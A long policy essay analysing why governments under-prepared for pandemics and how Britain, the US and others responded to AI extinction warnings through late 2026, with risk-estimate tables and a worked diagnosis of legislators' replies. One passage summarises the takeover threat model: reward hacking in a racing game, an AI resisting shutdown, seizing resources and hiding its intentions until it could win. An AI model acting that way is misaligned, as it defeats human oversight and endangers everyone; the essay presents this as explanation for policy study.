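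Officials assumed that contact tracing would control the outbreak with 200 deaths, but made no plan to use it on a large scale against the one with 820,000. They believed that tracing could stop a disease like SARS but not influenza, which spreads faster and often without symptoms. Their reason therefore had little to do with the number of deaths, although the plans resemble an extreme case of scope insensitivity. In terms of the benchmark, their mistake was about *r*, the share of the risk that a measure would remove. They were probably right about influenza, but they never asked whether tracing could stop a pandemic caused by something else.

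Short electoral horizons explain decisions about funding better than decisions about planning. At a 3 per cent annual risk, a minister has about a 6 per cent chance of facing a pandemic in two years and 17 per cent in six, so spending on hospitals today will usually bring more credit. Hallett accepts that politicians may be tempted to focus on immediate problems. But updating a strategy costs little and voters would hardly have noticed, so elections do not explain well why three health secretaries left the strategy unchanged for nearly a decade. Jeremy Hunt, who held the post for almost six of those years, could not recall anyone advising him that it needed an update.

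Causes other than bias also contributed, including austerity. Public services were running close to or beyond capacity before the pandemic, and Northern Ireland's health department said it lacked the resources to act on a warning in its own risk register. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office, said her staff could not realistically have prepared several pandemic scenarios. Osborne responded to such complaints by arguing that controlling public spending had allowed the government to borrow heavily when Covid-19 came. He may be right about the borrowing, but borrowed money could not create a trained tracing service in a few weeks.

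Responsibility was also so divided that lawyers at the inquiry called the charts of it "spaghetti diagrams". Officials ran separate programmes for influenza and for rarer, deadlier infections and never combined them, so nobody was responsible for the danger that fell between the two. From late 2018, the government moved many of its emergency planners to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and paused much of the work that followed Cygnus. A no-deal exit was a real emergency with a fixed date, and some of the planning for it later helped to protect supplies of medicine. Moving staff to it could have been a sound decision, but it does not explain the gaps in pandemic planning over the previous seven years.

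Pandemics were well placed to get governments' attention before Covid-19. They had precedents, an official probability, a place at the top of the risk register and a profession devoted to studying them. This led governments to make plans and run exercises, but mostly for the scenario that officials had already written down. A risk with neither a precedent nor an entry on the register has no default scenario, and perhaps no official whose job is to consider it, so it will probably receive less attention than pandemics did. The exception is when a vivid story takes the place of a precedent, as memories of 1918 did for a virus at one army base. This comparison does not show that every such risk deserves more attention, because officials should leave some dangers off the register.

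### Preparedness since the pandemic

Britain has been slow to reform even after the experience of Covid-19, which suggests that inexperience was not the main problem. It has improved its risk assessment, which since 2022 has included broader pandemic scenarios. But in July 2024, more than four years after ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy, they had still not replaced it. A 2022 government plan to improve resilience set some deadlines as late as 2030, and the official in charge of crisis response told the inquiry that it came with no new money.

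Hallett gave Britain's four governments six months to respond to her ten recommendations, including a new strategy and a national pandemic exercise every three years. They had responded by January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. That autumn the UK government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in its history. Pegasus avoided the narrow choice of disease in Cygnus by using an invented enterovirus instead of influenza, but an exercise is only a first step towards fixing the weaknesses it reveals.

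Other countries' efforts have also been uneven. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left the hardest question, how to share dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, for later talks. The United States had already announced that it would leave the WHO, and it did so in January 2026. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines.

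The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., defended those cancellations by arguing that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against respiratory infections. Most vaccine researchers reject that claim because the Covid-19 vaccines greatly reduced deaths. Since Kennedy drew his mistaken view from the pandemic itself, fading memory is a poor explanation for the cancellations.

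## How governments answered AI extinction warnings, 2023 to August 2026

In 2023, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. British and American leaders later talked about that danger much less, but both governments kept testing advanced AI models. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make a company withdraw two of them.

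### The warning

The danger would come from AI that outperforms people at nearly every task. Developers train such a system by rewarding good results rather than writing its goals line by line, and it can learn to pursue something other than what they wanted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes an AI, rewarded for collecting points in a racing game, that went in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. A far more capable system with a flawed goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off and to gain control of resources, since both would help it achieve almost any goal. Hadshar, summarizing a forecasting tournament, lists ways it might then kill everyone, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and using up what people need to survive. It might also hide its intentions until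 it was strong enough to win, so people might not get a second chance.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the best-known version of the warning. In one sentence, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave no probability and proposed no measures, so governments could agree with them without knowing how much to spend.

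### Estimates of the probability

Individual estimates cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Group estimates are more useful, but they answer different questions.

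The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They worked in teams and could win money for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and gave different groups three versions of a question about extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a more recent figure from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.

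Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

| Source | What the question asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hadshar (2022 tournament) | AI reducing the population below 5,000 by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% (medians) |
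| Hadshar (2022 tournament) | AI killing more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% (medians) |
| Grace and colleagues | AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues | The same outcome because people cannot control AI | 10% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues | The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 5% (median) |
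| *The Economics of p(doom)* (Metaculus, March 2026) | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% from all causes, about 3 points of it from AI (mean) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The last figure, which looks the most alarming, is an estimate for catastrophe rather than extinction. A catastrophe in that study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed), or less tangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

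The medians from Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers are a rough guide at best. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way those advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered each question, but the same gap had appeared in the 2022 survey. The narrower question may have suggested a more vivid story, as the description of Linda does.

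Even at 0.38 per cent, the lowest figure in the table, a $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save American lives worth about $1.7 trillion under the benchmark. But superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2030 at one in a million. If the programme reduced only that early risk, it would be worth about $440 million, and an official who trusted the superforecasters could sensibly wait. The decision therefore depends on whether work has to start now to reduce the later risk, and on how much of the risk a programme would remove, which nobody knows for extinction. Saeri and colleagues' experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures would cut the 21.5 per cent to about 12 per cent, but the study did not define those measures.

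### Britain, from Bletchley to Paris

In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that humanity could, in the most extreme cases, lose control of AI completely, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction or set any binding limit.

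Sunak's government also founded the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It grew out of a taskforce to which the government had committed £100 million. Companies gave the institute access voluntarily, and it could not block a release. At the summit, governments also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio, which suggests that ministers did not think the danger ridiculous.

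The tone changed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. Britain complained that the text did too little about national security. Brookings welcomed the move away from existential risk because it considered other harms more urgent.

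Days later, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and emphasized crime, cyberattacks and weapons. Although this language suggested that Britain had dropped the subject of extinction, the institute launched a £15 million fund that July for research on alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and it is central to the extinction warning. Britain put off the harder step of regulation. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

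### The United States, from deregulation to export controls

In October 2023 Joe Biden's White House issued an order that made AI safety federal policy and called for standardized testing of AI systems. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, along with its testing and reporting duties for developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Days later, his White House replaced it with a policy of enhancing America's "global AI dominance". In December 2025 he signed another order to curb states' power to regulate AI.

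But his administration kept some of the government's ability to test AI models. It renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to evaluate advanced models for threats to national security.

On 2 June 2026 Trump went further, signing an order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies must develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and decide which models are capable enough for the system to cover. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026)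 calls it the administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance, but the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models.

Officials disagreed among themselves, so a single judgement about what "the administration" believed would be misleading. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump had pulled the order at the last minute a week earlier. The president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director revived it despite opposition from David Sacks, an influential opponent of regulation.

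Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. In response, Anthropic disabled both models. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

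The episode shows that the US government could keep a model off the market almost immediately, without a new law, but it is poor evidence that officials feared extinction. A system that escaped human control would be dangerous regardless of its users' nationality, so restricting foreign users would do little to reduce that danger. The decision also seems to have been hasty. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and were not legally required to.

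Congress was considering a more deliberate response in the form of a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House. The bill would give the government's testing centre $100 million a year and require outside auditors to check whether developers were doing enough about catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Transformer reported in June 2026 that many safety groups opposed the bill, mostly because it would block state regulation, and that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections.

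### What legislators said they believed

Much of the evidence about individual legislators comes from campaigners. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a statement that the campaign group ControlAI promoted in its briefings. The statement cites calls by Nobel laureates and company heads for action on extinction risk, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian could sign it out of respect for those experts without having a view on how likely extinction is.

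*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page promoting Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements by American politicians from both parties. One called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another, objecting to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and also complained that the ban would destroy federalism. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but senators had many reasons to oppose it, including child safety and states' rights.

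Campaigners chose whom to brief and which remarks to quote, so neither collection can show how common these views are. The collections also contain no probability estimates. To compare legislators with experts, researchers would need to ask a random sample a precise question, such as the one in the 2022 tournament, and collect the answers anonymously.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptical researchers argue that the estimates deserve little trust. Only 15 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every job only by 2116, although the two questions are nearly equivalent. In a related study of college graduates, estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The tournament's experts were not a neutral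 sample either. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives AI risk high priority, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters.

Critics also doubt that the technology is close to being dangerous. In July 2025 Brookings argued that progress had slowed and that there was no evidence AI agents could soon do research even as well as an ordinary technician. It cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. LeCun argues that people will develop defences as AI improves, just as they developed spam filters. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places.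 *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, describes other critics who think that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

The claims about slow progress have held up poorly. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same month that Brookings published its article. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By June 2026 Anthropic's AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. The people who expected the least progress were the least accurate, and Todd's scoring of later forecasts showed the same pattern. But this does not settle the argument about extinction, because the tournament's forecasters who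 were most accurate on short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long run than the others.

Field found that many AI experts knew little about the arguments for the danger. Only 21 per cent of the 111 he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. The rest had not considered this argument and rejected it; they did not know of it. But concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

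Those grounds don't justify dismissing LeCun's argument. *Why They Disagree* compares his reasoning with Yampolskiy's and finds that the two agree about the present state of AI and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Defences against spam improved because early failures were harmless. That history offers little reassurance if a first serious loss of control over AI could be fatal, but LeCun may be right if systems fail in small ways first.

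The point about remote populations is a good objection to extinction forecasts, but it matters less for policy than it seems to. Even if AI could never kill everyone, the superforecasters' figures would still imply about a 1.75 per cent chance of it killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Removing a tenth of that risk would save American lives worth more than $770 billion, 77 times the cost of the $10 billion programme.

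Part of the dispute may be about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a 2023 debate between 11 sceptics and 11 worried forecasters. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's was 20 per cent. Their estimates for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at about 30 and 40 per cent.

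An official who relies on LeCun or the superforecasters is following credible experts, which is not a bias. But the superforecasters do not support doing nothing about AI. When the organizers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, they gave AI the largest share.

### How well the four explanations fit

Normalcy bias predicts that governments will respond more to events than to risk estimates, and the timing partly fits. AI researchers' median answers to the two risk questions asked in both 2022 and 2023 did not change, but between the surveys ChatGPT appeared and Britain began planning a summit. The American order of June 2026 also followed growing attention to what new models could do in cyberattacks. But ChatGPT and the newer models' abilities were real evidence too, and ministers may have learned something new about expert opinion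 from the public warnings of 2023. The turn away from the subject in 2025 fits normalcy bias less well, because both countries had changed governments since Bletchley and Trump's officials openly put winning the AI race first.

The absurdity heuristic poorly explains Britain's response in 2023, when the prime minister discussed the risk of losing control of AI and funded research into it. It could help explain why American officials later built tests for cyberattacks but said so little about extinction. They may have found extinction too strange to take seriously, believed in the risk but feared ridicule, or preferred to start with a danger they could measure. Their public statements are consistent with all three.

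There is almost no evidence either way on scope insensitivity, because neither government published what it would pay to prevent disasters of different sizes. The advice officials received could also have hidden differences in size, because the Delphi study's top category included both a disaster that killed a million people and one that killed everyone.

Some electoral incentives favoured action. Transformer profiled a US Senate candidate, Mallory McMorrow, who was campaigning on existential risks from AI and evidently expected some voters to care. The midterms made a bipartisan bill harder to pass, more because of rivalry between the parties than because of reluctance to make sacrifices now for later benefits. Britain may also have failed to act because it lacked power, since American companies develop most of the leading models and could refuse it access.

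Outsiders cannot yet check what US officials concluded about losing control of AI. The administration classified its tests, and the government had not published the June directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* examined it.

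## A worked diagnosis of the September 2026 AI warnings

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Over the following week, dozens of members of Congress called for action, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Because so many officials responded to the same warning within a week, investigators can compare their responses.

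### From a resignation to a stalled bill

Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his equity when he left. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that it could happen in the next few years. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

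Most of the legislators who responded were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" for shutting down AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee on the subject, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was drafting with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

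The administration dismissed the warning. On 10 September reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any," and said he worried about losing the AI race to China. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that the warnings were little more than fear of data centres and of change, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), citing Bloomberg. On 14 September Trump compared the idea of an AI takeover to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, all of which he called hoaxes. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him assuring a conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

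The Senate bill lost momentum within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

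### The election and the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, but the vote was hardly about extinction. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the Senate victory to frustration with Trump. James Talarico, who won a Texas Senate seat, had campaigned mainly on everyday costs and wealthy donors, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026).

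Several Democrats nevertheless used the victory to press for faster action on AI. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper complained in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted independent evaluation of AI models and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for mandatory evaluations, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

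On 1 December Democratic senators chose Chuck Schumer over Chris Van Hollen as majority leader (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Schumer had led an earlier bipartisan effort on AI, which produced a report in May 2024 recommending at least $32 billion in spending over three years. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that any AI legislation would be difficult to pass. In early December Senator Elissa Slotkin went much further than either candidate. She called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026). She also proposed a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy.

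Even after winning the election, Democrats could not pass these plans alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hickenlooper expected his party to hold at most 56 seats. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 Senate votes and two-thirds of the House.

The European Commission called for global rules in the week Coxon resigned, ahead of a planned summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. EU law already required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU also has few leading AI companies, so it would lose less from global limits than the United States would.

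Trump claimed on 14 September that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. But on 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Chinese officials face no competitive elections, so fear of voters cannot explain their past caution or their new interest. They may believe the warning, or hope that talk of safety will slow the country that is ahead.

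### What four months of delay would cost

An investigator has to ask whether waiting was a mistake before looking for a bias. If a law would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, and Congress passes it in January 2027 instead of September 2026, the country goes without its protection for four more months.

Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent in a decade, spread evenly, comes to about 0.33 per cent over a four-month delay. Removing a tenth of that risk would save about 113,000 American lives in expectation, worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the value used earlier. On the superforecasters' figure of one in a million by 2030, the same proportional reduction would save between one and two lives, worth about $18 million.

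The two estimates therefore support opposite decisions. If the superforecasters are right, Congress should take the extra months to write a better law, because a badly drafted one could easily do more than $18 million of harm. If Hubinger is right, almost any law that works would be worth passing at once. Superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress since 2022, which is a reason to distrust their figure but doesn't show that his is correct. Even an official who gave his figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right would put the expected cost of the delay at about $15 billion.

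Postponing a law until January is therefore not clearly an error, but refusing a cheap inquiry into which estimate is more accurate is much harder to justify.

### Six responses

The table lists six of the replies. The fifth column shows which of the four explanations tested here best fits each reply, though some of the fits are poor.

| Who | Words | Action | Stated reason | Explanation that fits | Rival explanation | Evidence that would decide |
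|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | AI takeover is a "hoax" | Opposed new limits from Congress | The same people predicted death from global warming; China must not win | Absurdity heuristic | Rivalry with China | What his technical briefings concluded, if he had any |
| Emil Michael, Pentagon | The warnings are fear of data centres and change | Proposed to rely on competition and cooperation | Predictions of doom keep recurring | Absurdity heuristic | Sincere doubt | A Pentagon study of loss of control from before September |
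| Anonymous senior Democrat | "I think he's wrong" | Backed a select committee | Extreme predictions undermine credibility | Absurdity heuristic | Sincere doubt | Which step of the argument the member rejects |
| Mike Johnson, House Speaker | Fears of extinction are overstated | Planned no vote on AI safety before the election | Companies can regulate themselves; a halt would help China | None clearly | Party loyalty | Whether he would allow a vote on testing alone |
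| Democrats such as Joe Morelle | A top priority for the next Congress | Deferred the matter to 2027 | Republicans controlled both chambers | Short electoral horizon, weakly | Lack of power | Whether they hold votes early in 2027 |
| Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Both wanted a bill | Held no committee vote before the election | No agreement between the parties | Short electoral horizon, weakly | Dispute over the bill's contents | Drafts showing what each side rejected, and when |

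Trump gave his fullest argument on 21 September, in a post printed in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). He wrote that the people who now say AI will kill us are "the same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. It is reasonable to judge a warning by the record of the people who give it, so his argument should be answered on its facts.

The people warning about AI are mostly not the people who warned about the climate. Coxon and Hubinger are AI researchers, and neither made his name by forecasting the climate. The twelve-year figure probably comes from press coverage of a 2018 IPCC report, which described how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 °C. The report did not predict that everyone would be dead by then, and 2030 had not yet arrived. Trump also wrote that the planet had been cooling, which is false.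 If he meant climate scientists, their main forecasts of warming have held up well, so their record would be a reason to listen to them. Even if a past prediction had failed, that would lower the odds of the new one only slightly, by the Bayes test described earlier.

His argument fits the absurdity heuristic because he attacked the warning's source and mocked its robot imagery without naming a flawed step in its reasoning. His concern about China could justify refusing to slow AI development even if the danger were real, but it isn't a reason to call the danger a hoax. His government's actions were more cautious than his words, since it had set up tests of powerful models in June. In the same post, he promised to be careful and said that law enforcement could rein companies in.

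Michael likewise dismissed the warnings partly because of their style, which he attributed to well-crafted tweets. But he also argued that competition and cooperation with the government would keep the risks under control, a claim that others can check. Coxon had described competition as part of the danger because it pushes companies to move faster than they think safe, so the two men had a real disagreement about its effect.

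Michael might have wanted to discredit Anthropic's researchers because the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with the company at the time and had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Coxon had accused Anthropic of recklessness, however, which weakens this explanation, because an official who wanted to embarrass the company could have agreed with him.

The anonymous Democrat, a ranking member (the minority party's most senior member on a committee), told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. That is close to a definition of the absurdity heuristic, since it treats the size of the predicted disaster as a reason to discount the evidence for it. It could also be a sensible rule for someone who hears exaggerated claims from lobbyists every day.

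This reply is the most informative of the six because it was anonymous. A member who believed Coxon but feared ridicule or the voters could have safely said so, but this one expressed disbelief. The same member supported a select committee, partly because it would spare other members' staff the work of learning about AI. Research on bystanders recommends giving one office the responsibility, though doing so may also look like leaving the problem to somebody else.

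Johnson's reply shows that a refusal need not fit any of the four explanations. At a press conference on 15 September, he argued that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This is a poor answer to a warning about a race, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival. But a weak argument is not evidence of a particular bias. He also said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, which suggests he was willing to hear more.

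### Four days before the recess

When Solender reported on 11 September, the House had four days of business left before the election, all in the following week, and members would then leave for six weeks. In those four days a bill would have had to pass a committee, the House and the Senate, and neither party had agreed on a text. The calendar alone therefore explains why no major law passed before 3 November, whatever members believed.

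The lack of time does not fully explain how leaders used the days they had. Johnson planned a vote that week on a bill about data centres, which visibly affect voters' electricity bills. This fits the electoral explanation, which predicts that leaders will give floor time to measures with visible benefits over preventive ones. But the data-centre bill was also narrow, and a leader with four days would choose a simple bill over a complicated one even if no election were coming.

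Smaller measures on AI safety were available too. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were asking for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control. Such testing is similar to the cheap study that helps distinguish disbelief from fear of voters. Leaders scheduled no vote before the recess. But Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally, so declining to pass his bill was not the same as refusing to investigate the risk. Another Republican senator, John Kennedy, planned to seek passage of a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. He thought a broader bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably after them too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

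The six-week recess was itself a product of the election, since members use it to campaign. Leaders could have shortened it, as Luna implied by requesting a special session. The election took up legislators' time, which a longer session would have been enough to fix. That is different from making legislators fear the voters, which is what a short electoral horizon means.

Members showed little sign of fearing that voters would punish them for discussing AI. Every seat in the House was on the ballot, yet many representatives demanded action within days. Senator Ben Ray Luján, who also faced voters that November, called for a select committee five weeks before the election (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that voters had been pressing legislators about AI's effects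 on jobs, local communities and national security. However, calling for action carried little risk for members, and voting for a pause that might threaten jobs or investment would have been a harder test.

Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but he still wanted the industry to regulate itself first, with Congress perhaps turning some of the industry's rules into law later. Tillis was retiring and Cruz had won a six-year term in 2024, so neither was defending his seat. Their positions probably had more to do with their views on regulation than with re-election, though both may have wanted to help their party.

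In the same period, California enacted a law on independent auditors of AI products, even though most seats in its legislature were up for election in November. An approaching election therefore does not always prevent action on AI. But Democrats controlled both chambers, and legislators had been working on the measure before Coxon resigned.

### Why Democrats and the two senators waited

Morelle and other Democrats spoke of tackling AI in 2027, which they had been planning to do before Coxon's warning. In June, Lieu said he would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year", the Miami Herald reported. He belonged to a House Democratic panel that was preparing AI policies in case the party won, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). In August, Semafor found great enthusiasm among House Democrats for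 regulating AI the following year. The warning thus raised the priority of a plan that already had a timetable.

The simplest explanation for the timetable is that Democrats, as the minority party, could not schedule votes. Waiting also had an electoral benefit. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, AI offered Democrats a clear contrast with Republicans before the midterms, if they could agree among themselves. A party that expects to win has a reason to leave a popular issue unresolved until it can take the credit. Democrats would wait until January under either explanation, so the delay is not evidence for one over the other.

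What they do after January will be more informative. Hickenlooper told the leadership candidates that the party had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election, with AI safety as one of its three priorities. He treated the next election as a reason to act quickly, whereas the electoral explanation usually predicts delay. But he also wanted a select committee to keep attention on AI and make Democrats the party that Americans trust. Elections reward work that voters can see, such as televised hearings. If Congress holds many hearings but gives little money to the staff who test models, electoral incentives will be a good explanation.

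Cruz blamed the delay of his bill on disagreement between the parties, and said he was frustrated that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The parties did disagree about substance. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, who was not part of the talks, opposed letting a weak federal standard override state laws. Nobody had published the bill, so outsiders could not tell whether the remaining disputes were serious or an excuse to wait.

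An investigator would normally check whether the objections disappeared after election day, but the election result made that test unreliable. Once Democrats knew they would control the Senate in January, they could expect a stronger bill by waiting, even if the election had never been the obstacle. Hickenlooper's complaint on 19 November shows that the Senate had still not acted two weeks after the election, but not why.

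### Where the diagnosis fails

The rival explanations predict many of the same statements. Party loyalty would lead Republicans to repeat their president's view, though Hawley, Luna and Tillis departed from it. Rivalry with China would make even officials who feared extinction reluctant to slow American companies.

Industry influence is harder to assess. AI companies were spending millions of dollars on lobbying, according to an article republished by Representative Lieu's office, but some of their leaders were asking for regulation. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. Trump, by contrast, asked why any industry would seek rules that could bankrupt it. Neither argument about motives settles whether the danger is real.

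Sincere doubt is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a sincere doubter and someone relying on the absurdity heuristic can say exactly the same thing. An official who has studied the arguments for a month may still tell a reporter only that the fears are overblown. Short quotations leave out technical reasons, so a news story without them is weak evidence that the official had none. Reporters also tend to choose striking remarks, which makes officials look more dismissive, or more alarmed, than they are.

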